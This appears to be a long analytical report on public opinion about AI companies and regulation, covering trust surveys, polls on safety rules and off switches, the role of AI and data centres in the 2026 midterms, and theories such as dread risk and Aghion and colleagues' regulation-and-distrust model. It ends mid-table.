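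Americans' trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly varies more by income than by age. Morning Consult found net trust of +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. Better-paid people may expect to gain more from AI, or they may trust large companies more in general, but these figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Other countries

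Americans are less trusting than people in most of the countries Morning Consult tracks. Laughlin concludes from ChatGPT's net trust in 28 countries that distrust is "almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world". Net trust averages about 10 points in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and about 41 in the other 24 countries, with Nigeria (80) and India (73) at the top.

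The country figures don't fit the conclusion very well. Russia (13), Sweden (11) and the Netherlands (10) all scored below the United States (18), while France, Italy, Poland, Germany and Japan scored only slightly higher, at 20 to 22. The high average outside the English-speaking countries comes mainly from Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, and English is the official language of Nigeria, the most trusting country. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly review of AI, describes a broader divide, in which South-East Asia is the most optimistic about AI and North America and Europe are both more sceptical.

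Trends support Laughlin's conclusion somewhat more. Among 15 countries with figures for the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. But it rose by about 5 points in Britain, and net trust in Gemini rose in all 15.

More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in all 28 countries, so "distrust" is also relative here. Differences between countries may partly reflect how people answer surveys, because respondents in some places give higher ratings to everything. Comparing ChatGPT with other well-known brands within each country would be a fairer test.

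### How people can use a product and distrust its maker

In Pew's February survey, 49% of US adults used AI chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults were in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. In the USC survey, most daily AI users did not trust big technology companies on data centres, though they were slightly less negative than other people.

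People seem to view AI products more favorably than the companies that make them. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was 18 points, about twice OpenAI's. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. But YouGov also found that Britons who knew of ChatGPT had a positive impression of it overall.

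Many uses of a chatbot also require little trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the user has little at stake. Someone who asks for a recipe can see whether it looks sensible before cooking it. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship, where users may reveal much more about themselves. The survey also found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, and some of them presumably had less choice because their employers expected it.

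Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Among adults who didn't use them, 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, and 45% said the same of not trusting chatbots to be accurate. The most common major reason, at 60%, was a lack of interest.

Americans in Morning Consult's May survey were more likely to expect AI to improve their daily lives than to harm them, by 7 points, but more likely to expect harm than benefit to democracy and elections, by 16 points. Someone with both expectations who gave up a chatbot would lose something useful and do very little to prevent the harm they expect to society.

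In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies, and every other institution on the list, more than the general public did. Using AI may have reassured them, but nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, so many were probably more trusting to begin with. Wider use has not made the public as a whole much more trusting. Chatbot use in Pew's surveys rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share with little or no confidence in the companies stayed the same.

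## What rules do people want, and how strongly?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and most support specific measures such as safety tests. Bans on more powerful AI are popular when the only alternative is no regulation, but much less so when people can choose milder rules. Despite this broad support for regulation, 3% of voters or fewer named AI or data centres as their top issue in polls around the November 2026 midterm elections. Many people want rules because of concerns such as jobs and electricity bills, which have little to do with whether companies can control their models.

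### From mild rules to bans

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share wanting more had risen 6 points since December 2025. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation, as did even a majority of people who said they love the technology (57%).

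People who expect AI to harm the country are the most likely to want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026), 83% of those who expected a very negative impact over the next ten years said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 57% among those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. The last figure is imprecise because that group was only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people.

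Majorities elsewhere want rules too. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% thought AI needs regulation. In Britain, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that laws and regulation would make 72% of people more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Being more comfortable with regulation is weaker than demanding it, but 88% also thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk to the public.

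The most detailed questions about particular rules come from the AI Policy Institute, a US organisation that campaigns for AI safety policy. Its report on an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), includes a lobbyist's call for "AI legislation now", but the institute publishes its questions in full, so readers can check them for slanted wording. For *AI Toplines* (2026), the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. The table shows some of those results beside results from the September Quinnipiac University Poll, ordered roughly from the mildest rule to the strictest.

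| Rule | Pollster | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation in general | Navigator Research | 66% | 12% (want less) |
| Protection for AI company employees who report dangers to the government | AI Policy Institute | 69% | 14% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% | 9% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% |
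| Formal review before release, similar to that for new drugs | AI Policy Institute | 68% | 20% (prefer light-touch oversight) |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | AI Policy Institute | 63% | 17% (prefer no regulation) |
| Nearly the same ban, with safety rules as the alternative | AI Policy Institute | 21% | 66% (prefer safety rules) |

Support doesn't fall steadily as the rules get stricter. Whistleblower protection is mild and close to disclosure, because it helps the government learn things a company might have kept to itself. Compulsory testing is a much greater burden on a company, and a drug-style review is close to licensing if the reviewers can refuse approval. Yet about seven in ten voters backed each of the three. People may be judging these proposals by their similar purpose rather than by the burden on companies.

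Many people also want AI development to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do about the pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The question was about companies, so some of these people may want restraint without wanting a law. In a March Ipsos survey, cited by the consumer group Public Citizen in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Polls differ on how many people think AI is moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that half of voters thought so, while AP-NORC found that 64% of adults did.

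Support for a complete halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Similarly, 63% in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred a ban to no regulation. But when people could choose something milder, only 21% in that poll wanted the ban, and only 30% in Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop. So perhaps a quarter of Americans would choose a halt over other ways of making AI safer, and many more would accept one if they thought nothing else would be done.

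Superintelligence may be an exception. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building it, though voters can oppose this without wanting to make it illegal.

### Demands about human control

Some of the highest support is for keeping AI under control. About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's September poll wanted the government to make this a high priority, and Labow notes that Democrats and Republicans agreed. About as many said the same of protecting American workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports much lower figures for promoting technological innovation (about half) and competing with China (slightly fewer). AP-NORC asked about humanity's control over AI, though, not developers' control over their own models.

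The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about control:

- The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" (86% agreed, 6% disagreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed (84% agreed, 7% disagreed).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it (82% agreed, 8% disagreed).

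The off-switch statement does not specify what the switch would be. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's own analysis of the poll, describes several possibilities: restricting access to the specialised chips that run AI, withdrawing access to a deployed model, or cutting off a data centre's power and network. Voters who pictured a shutdown button in a server room and voters who pictured a licensing system for chips could both have agreed, although licensing chips would intervene far more in the industry.

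The statement about Congress combines two claims: that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it. Few people would want Congress to ignore a risk they have just been told is serious. The statement also doesn't specify what Congress should do, so people could agree with it whether they favor disclosure, a ban, or something in between.

Of the three statements, the one about smarter-than-human AI is the most closely related to perceived developer control. But someone who fully trusts OpenAI to control its models could still agree with it, expecting OpenAI to pass the test easily. Others may want proof because they don't know whether developers are in control. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, 73% doubted developers' control or were unsure about it, not far from the 82% who wanted a demonstration three years later. Demand for proof is probably more widespread than outright doubt.

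### How much does the wording matter?

*Agreement bias* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree to be polite, and others because thinking of an objection takes more effort. All three of the institute's control statements were in favour of more control, so agreement bias would have raised support for each. A pollster could check by giving half the sample an opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI without first showing that they can control it. If 82% agreed with the original but only 65% disagreed with the reverse, true support would probably lie in between. The bias may be small, though, since the format made little difference to the AIMS questions about governments.

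The lack of any stated drawbacks may matter more, because it is hard to object to an off switch that has none. A real one might be expensive, make AI services less reliable or give hackers a new target, and the results don't distinguish people who would accept all that from people who wouldn't. When the institute described a single proposal together with its critics' arguments, support was lower, between 55% and 71%. Those proposals were also more specific, though, which gives people more to disagree with.

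The institute compared eight of its own questions about federal oversight to see how much the framing mattered. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of advanced models to 78% for safety rules over no regulation. It concluded that support persists across framings, and oversight did win every time by at least five to two. But the questions differed in policy as well as wording. The 59% result came from a question about government testing that included critics' warnings of too much government influence over private companies. The 78% result came from a choice between safety rules that would stop AI from being used to make biological weapons and a system that put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would choose the second option, whatever they thought of regulation.

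A better test of wording keeps the policy fixed and changes only the alternative, as the institute did with its questions about bans. Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was safety rules. The same voters answered both questions, so at least 42% of them (63 minus 21) preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safety rules. Support for a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with AI rules.

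Answer options also affect the size of a majority. In Annenberg's spring survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed one in their community. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey that found seven in ten opposed. Opposition may have grown over the spring, but the neutral option probably explains much of Annenberg's lower figure.

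Support also differed between Quinnipiac's poll, where 86% backed safety standards, and the AI Policy Institute's, where 71% backed compulsory testing. Undecided people explain part of this gap. The institute let people choose "not sure", and 16% did, while only 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer for or against. Among people who took a side, support was 91% in Quinnipiac's poll and 85% in the institute's.

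### What happens when rules have a price?

When pollsters make Americans choose between safety and innovation, most choose safety. In a Fox News poll from May, 80% of registered voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public first and 19% wanted it to put promoting innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A smaller majority of voters under 30, 66%, chose protecting the public. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing AI for safety and 19% wanted it to help American companies develop AI quickly.

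When Quinnipiac asked about safety standards that might slow AI development, 86% supported them. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a slowdown is hardly a drawback to them and may even have made the standards more attractive. A harder test would be to ask about standards that might lead to something people don't want, such as fewer new medicines or a weaker economy. AP-NORC found that most adults consider economic growth a highly important aim of AI policy, but people rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between growth and human control.

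Competition with China has more effect on the results, though not in every poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News survey in which about eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters were much more closely divided when Napolitan News Service asked whether limited regulation or strict rules were the bigger risk. Careful development sounds sensible and, unlike strict rules, needn't involve the government. Napolitan's question also presented a Chinese lead as a possible result of regulation, so supporters of strict rules had to accept that risk.

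The AI Policy Institute's results fit this explanation. After reading arguments on both sides, including opponents' argument that China would carry on without restrictions, only 55% of its respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. This was the lowest support for any proposal it presented this way. But 71% cared more about keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies than about giving developers freedom to innovate, while only 17% said the opposite. Fear of China can therefore lead people to support some rules, such as export controls or security requirements for AI companies, while making them wary of others.

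### Does AI decide how people vote?

AI is a low priority for most voters, although it has become more important to them. In Navigator Research's October survey, 21% chose it as one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% in December 2025. In the October survey, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 44% chose jobs and the economy.

Figures from polls around the midterms ranged from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let voters name any issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) discusses an October NBC News poll, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a result from NBC's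 exit poll.

| What the answer measured | Poll | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue for the person's vote, in their own words | New York Times/Siena, from Hashim and colleagues | Under 0.5% |
| What drove the person's vote | Cygnal, from Mills | 1% |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, from Reason | 3% |
| One of five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 21% |
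| A crucial or major factor in the person's vote | NBC News exit poll, from Gage | 56% |

These results are compatible, because a voter whose main concern was food prices could also call data centres a major factor, especially if she blamed them for her electricity bill. The exit-poll question also prompted voters by mentioning data centres, which an open question doesn't do. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

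Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the midterm results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that it decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, though he thinks the Democrats' victory makes strong AI legislation much more likely. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions on data centres.

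Candidates' success is weak evidence either way, because President Trump and his party were unpopular for many other reasons. Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had records of supporting faster AI development. This would be evidence of voters' views on AI only if such records were less common among Republicans who won, but Republicans in Congress tended to support data centres. Reason reports that Democrats whose advertising focused on data centres tended to do worse than those whose advertising didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue gave voters little reason to prefer one over the other. Campaigns may also have used these advertisements most in districts that were already difficult to win.

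Local ballot measures are better evidence, since people voted on data centres and nothing else. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Unlike poll answers, these votes had practical consequences, so they show that the opposition is serious. But they took place in communities where somebody had put the issue on the ballot, and they concerned buildings rather than the behaviour of models.

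People can want tough rules on AI even when the issue is a low priority for them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But because the issue is a low priority, a politician who ignores a popular AI rule may lose few votes.

### Other reasons for wanting rules

Fear of job losses is probably as important a reason for wanting regulation as doubt about companies' control over their models. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and 30% feared for their own jobs. In the Ipsos survey that Public Citizen cites, almost three-quarters wanted the government to act to prevent job losses. People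 can have this fear even if they think companies control their models. An accountant, for example, may want regulation because a model does accounting work as well as its developer intended.

People oppose data centres for similarly ordinary reasons, and electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) were common ones in Quinnipiac's March poll. Opinion changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was evenly split in September 2025, with 44% in support, and moved to outright opposition before the midterms. Some of this opposition may turn into general support for AI regulation, because people who dislike a nearby data centre have a reason to want rules for the company that owns it. The AI Policy Institute's question about data centres with "guardrails" combined safety requirements, transparency rules and help for workers who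 lose their jobs, so its results can't show which of the three mattered to respondents.

Pew's February survey showed that concern about privacy is widespread too, and some members of Cygnal's focus groups wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office and state governor with advertisements about holding the industry to account. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies to living costs or corruption, but some candidates promised to protect children, and others warned of the dangers of AI itself.

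When Navigator Research asked people for their top two worries about AI, safety was the most common, chosen by 44%. Effects on the economy, such as job losses, and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn skills, were each chosen by 35%. The safety category included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so most of its examples involve people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

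Some voters may not have had a particular harm in mind. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the discussion Mills covered that people were angry because "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". That sounds more like a loss of personal control than a judgement about whether OpenAI or Google can control a model.

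## Why would doubts about control make people want government oversight?

Psychologists and economists have suggested at least four reasons why people who doubt that a company can control a technology might want the government to oversee it. The technology may frighten them. They may be unable to judge it, and so rely on their opinion of whoever manages it. They may think that even a bad regulator is better than leaving careless firms alone. Or they may feel powerless in their own lives and want the state to provide order. Researchers developed these ideas before ChatGPT existed, mostly by studying subjects such as nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and business permits. Several of their studies measured something other than a developer's control over its product, which matters when applying the ideas to AI.

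### Dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued from accident and economic data that people accept much greater risks from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards that others impose on them, such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, rated 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns and nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. These covered, for example, whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people dread it.

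Averaging everyone's ratings gave each hazard a profile of nine numbers. Many of the scales overlapped. For example, people tend to think they can control the hazards they choose to face. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for reducing overlapping scales to a few underlying ones, called factors. It uses the correlations between the scales across all 30 hazards to find the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation, then a second, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. A scale's *loading* on a factor, between −1 and 1, shows how closely the two move together.

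In a 1978 study, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in how people rated hazards. Researchers later called them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) describes a version of the study with more hazards and 18 scales. Hazards that scored high on dread seemed to people uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, unfair, threatening to future generations and hard to reduce. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) defined dread similarly. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation.

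In *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), nuclear power came at or near the worst end of all nine scales, and almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one. Official safety analysts had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths. People would probably rate advanced AI similarly, because it is new, hard to understand and difficult to avoid, and many think it could kill on a huge scale. If they also believed that its developers couldn't control it, they would probably dread it more and want stricter rules.

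The trouble with this prediction is what "control" meant in these studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans and reprinted its questions. The control scale asks how far you can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence" while engaging in the activity. This is closer to personal control than to perceived developer control. The results for four of the hazards show why the difference matters:

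| Hazard | Control by the exposed person (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Dread (1–7) | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 20 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Handguns | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 77 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 34 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Nuclear power | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

Participants gave the least risky item a perceived risk of 10 and scored the others relative to it. The last column gives averages for two groups, and a figure below 1 means people would accept more risk than there is now. This figure is a rough measure of demand for regulation, because participants were told that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation.

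An airline passenger can do almost nothing to survive a crash, and a crash kills many people at once. Yet participants thought flying could be a little riskier and still be acceptable. Perhaps they believed that pilots, airlines and regulators had the danger under control. If so, people mind lacking personal control much less when somebody competent is in charge, and doubts about AI developers would matter because they remove that reassurance. But none of the nine scales measured confidence in the people running a technology, so these results can't confirm this explanation.

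Even personal control had little connection with perceived risk on its own. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 95 laypeople and found a correlation of only −0.07 between the two across the 30 hazards, compared with 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for the likelihood that an accident would be fatal. In the 1978 factor analysis, control loaded mainly on the unknown factor (−0.83) and only weakly on the factor later called dread (−0.24). In answers that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013, it loaded mainly on dread (−0.88) and less on the unknown factor (−0.34). Both samples were small, but "uncontrollable" is evidently not a fixed part of dread.

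It is also uncertain whether perceiving more risk makes people want action. In 1978, people tended to want the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but on average participants wanted almost no reduction. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the 30 hazards had become safer since the 1970s, partly through regulation. If so, dread could have more influence on opinion about AI, which has fewer rules.

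These correlations compare hazards with one another, but the question about AI is whether people who see more risk in it want more regulation than other people do. Slovic and colleagues also compared people judging the same hazard. Those who thought it riskier usually wanted its risk reduced more, with a correlation of 0.43 on average and 0.58 for nuclear power. The average correlation between perceived risk and personal control was only −0.09.

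Their study of accidents is the most relevant to developers' control over AI models. They asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Some had familiar causes, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people. Others suggested that a safety system had failed or that nobody fully understood the technology, such as a reactor accident that killed one person or faulty steering in a new car model that killed three. The women wanted more effort to prevent a repeat of this second kind of accident, which revealed a new danger, and the number of deaths did not affect how much effort they wanted. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that a harmless incident in which an AI model does something its developer tried to prevent could create more demand for regulation than a deadly accident with an ordinary cause.

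### Trust in place of knowledge

Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI model is safe. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, argued that people who lack the knowledge to judge a hazard rely on their trust in whoever manages it. They asked 91 participants about 25 hazards. For hazards that participants knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw less risk and more benefit. For hazards that participants knew well, trust was not significantly related to perceived risk or benefit.

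If AI works the same way, doubts about a company's control should make AI seem riskier, especially to people who know little about the technology. A software engineer who works with models every day could judge the risk from experience instead. But Siegrist and Cvetkovich studied trust in the authorities that manage a hazard, and someone can trust a regulator without trusting OpenAI.

*The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits* (Siegrist, 2000) is a better match for AI companies because it concerns trust in the institutions that use a technology, in this case gene technology. Siegrist used data from 1,001 Swiss citizens to test a causal model in which trust affects acceptance only indirectly. In the model, trust makes people see more benefit and less risk in the technology, and these two judgements determine whether they accept it.

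Distrust of AI companies could lead to demand for regulation by the same indirect path, in which people who doubt a company see its models as more dangerous and so want rules. But distrust could also increase that demand directly, without changing how risky the models seem. A shareholder can want an outside auditor without thinking fraud is likely, because a firm shouldn't check its own accounts. Similarly, someone could think an AI disaster is unlikely and still want a government body to test the models because they don't trust the company's own tests.

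The size of an indirect path is the product of its steps, which can make it small. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), a study of 33 hazards, each extra SD of trust in the authorities went with 0.16 SD less perceived risk. For the next step, from perceived risk to support for slowing AI down, Bullock and colleagues' figure was 0.49 SD. If both figures held for trust in AI companies, and both reflected cause and effect, losing one SD of trust would add only this much support through perceived risk:

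0.16 × 0.49 ≈ 0.08 SD

The two figures come from different people answering different questions, so this is only an illustration. But if distrust of AI companies had a much larger effect on demand for regulation, it would have to affect perceived risk more strongly than in Pauer and colleagues' study, or also affect demand directly.

The causes could also run the other way, since people who already dislike a technology may distrust the companies behind it for that reason. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared trust as a cause of accepting GM food in Britain with trust as a consequence of accepting it. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found evidence that trust is a consequence. People's attitudes to GM food seemed to shape how they judged the motives of those who gave them information, while their trust in those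 sources did not seem to affect how they reacted to the information. For AI, this would mean that someone first hates chatbots and then decides that OpenAI can't be trusted to control them.

These accounts are hard to separate with surveys. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a later review, concluded that the importance of trust varies between hazards and between groups of people, and that most studies were surveys that reveal little about causes.

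Siegrist and Cvetkovich's central finding has also failed to replicate. Pauer and colleagues published their plan in advance, then asked nearly the same questions of 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. People with more trust still perceived less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew more (−0.18) than among those who felt they knew less (−0.15). This reverses the original result, though the difference is too small to matter much in practice. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that people now depend less on authorities because they can look things up online. Either way, there is little reason to expect that doubts about AI companies matter only to people who don't understand AI.

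### A bad regulator can be better than none

Economists have a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to feel dread or ignorance. Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer, in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), started from the observation that countries where people trust one another less tend to regulate business more heavily. This is odd at first sight, because people in such countries often distrust their officials too. Their model explains it in four steps:

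1. Each person decides whether to become "civic", which takes some effort but means that they won't harm others for their own gain.
2. Some people start businesses. Civic owners do no harm, while uncivic owners impose costs on everyone else, for example by polluting.
3. The public decides whether businesses should need the government's permission to operate.
4. Officials enforce this rule, but they come from the same population as business owners, and uncivic officials take bribes.

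Voters then compare the harm they expect from unregulated firms with the cost of a regulator that may be corrupt. A simplified example shows how the comparison can favour the regulator. Suppose that there are ten firms, and that each brings the public a benefit of 10. Careless firms also do harm worth 30. A permit system costs the public 30 in total in delays and bribes. Because officials take bribes, it stops only half of the careless firms. The public's overall gain or loss is then:

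| Careless firms | No regulation | Corrupt regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | (10 × 10) − (2 × 30) = 40 | (9 × 10) − (1 × 30) − 30 = 30 |
| 6 of 10 | (10 × 10) − (6 × 30) = −80 | (7 × 10) − (3 × 30) − 30 = −50 |

With two careless firms, the permits cost more than they save. With six, even corrupt regulation leaves the public 30 better off than no regulation would. Each careless firm that the officials stop saves the public 20 (30 of harm minus 10 of lost benefit), so a regulator that stops half of them is worth its cost when more than three firms in ten are careless. If officials were more corrupt and stopped only a quarter, more than six in ten would have to be careless. Distrust of government therefore weakens the case for regulation but does not eliminate it, which would explain how people can want rules from a government they have little confidence in.

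The model also has a feedback loop. Where people expect heavy regulation and corrupt officials, they have less to gain from being civic, so fewer people try to be, and the resulting distrust keeps regulation popular. A country can therefore settle into high trust with few rules or low trust with many. Aghion and colleagues supported the model with comparisons between countries, individuals' survey answers, and changes in opinion after the end of socialism in Eastern Europe.

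In the original model, firms do harm because their owners are selfish, so the distrust is about motives. The arithmetic would be the same if firms did harm because they couldn't control their AI models, since voters care about the damage whatever its cause. But the regulator's job would be different, because the fines that make a selfish firm behave better can't supply engineering knowledge that nobody has. A regulator could still help by blocking AI models whose developers can't show that they are under control, provided it can tell which ones those are. People who doubt the companies' competence should therefore want regulation only if they think the government, or experts working for it, can recognise a dangerous AI model or are willing to stop all doubtful ones.

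Much of the evidence for the model concerns trust in other people generally, and someone who distrusts their neighbours may have no opinion of AI companies. Countries that differ in trust also differ in history, wealth and legal systems, any of which could affect how much they regulate. Pitlik and Kouba argued in *Does Social Distrust Always Lead to a Stronger Support for Government Intervention?* (2015) that the effect of distrusting other people depends on how much confidence someone has in the state and in large companies. This fits the numerical example, in which people don't want a useless regulator, but it means that distrust doesn't lead to demand for regulation everywhere. The model also leaves out other ways of restraining firms. If people could easily sue a developer for damage caused by its AI, they might see less need for permits.

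### Compensatory control

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues proposed in *God and the Government* (2008) that people need to see the world as orderly, and that those who feel they have little control over their own lives compensate by putting more faith in something external that keeps order, such as God or the state. In one experiment, half the participants recalled a recent happy event they had brought about, and half recalled one they'd had no control over. The second group then expressed more belief in a God who controls events. Because everyone recalled something pleasant, a bad mood is unlikely to explain the difference.

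Kay and colleagues found a similar effect on people's defence of their political system, but the effect depended on whether they saw the government as well-meaning. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives also tended to favour more government control.

Replications of the experiments have not found the predicted effects. *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs* (2018), by Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less control did believe in such a God more, but this was not true of the Dutch. *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control Do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception* (2018), by Van Elk and Lodder, tested the related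 prediction that people who feel a loss of control will see patterns where there are none, and found no effect.

Neither replication tested support for government, but they cast doubt on whether recalling an event changes people's sense of control enough to affect their beliefs, and the original finding about the political system relied on similar methods. The surveys are harder to dismiss, but they can't show which opinion came first or whether something else explains both. People with little money or education, for example, may feel less control over their lives and also have practical reasons to want more help from the state.

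Pauer and colleagues found indirect support for the theory in their study of 33 hazards. Trust in the authorities was more closely related to perceived risk among people who felt they had less personal control than they would like (−0.13) than among those who felt they had more (−0.10). The difference was statistically clear but small, and the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern for trust in authorities but not for trust in industry, which suggests people who feel powerless look to the government more than to companies.

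The theory predicts that people will want more regulation of AI if they feel they have no say over whether their employer, bank or doctor uses it, however well developers control their models. But someone who uses an unpredictable chatbot for fun, and can delete it at any time, has plenty of personal control even if its developer has very little.

The two beliefs could still be connected. If people want somebody to keep order, a company in control of its technology might satisfy them. If they saw evidence that it wasn't in control, the government would be the main alternative. Under compensatory control theory, doubts about developers would then increase demand for government oversight most among people who already feel powerless. This extension of the theory is speculative, because Kay and colleagues' experiments didn't examine companies in this role.

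### How to tell the explanations apart

A simple correlation between doubting AI companies and wanting regulation would fit all four explanations. They make different predictions about who should want regulation most and what would change their minds:

| Explanation | Who should want regulation most | What should reduce the demand |
|---|---|---|
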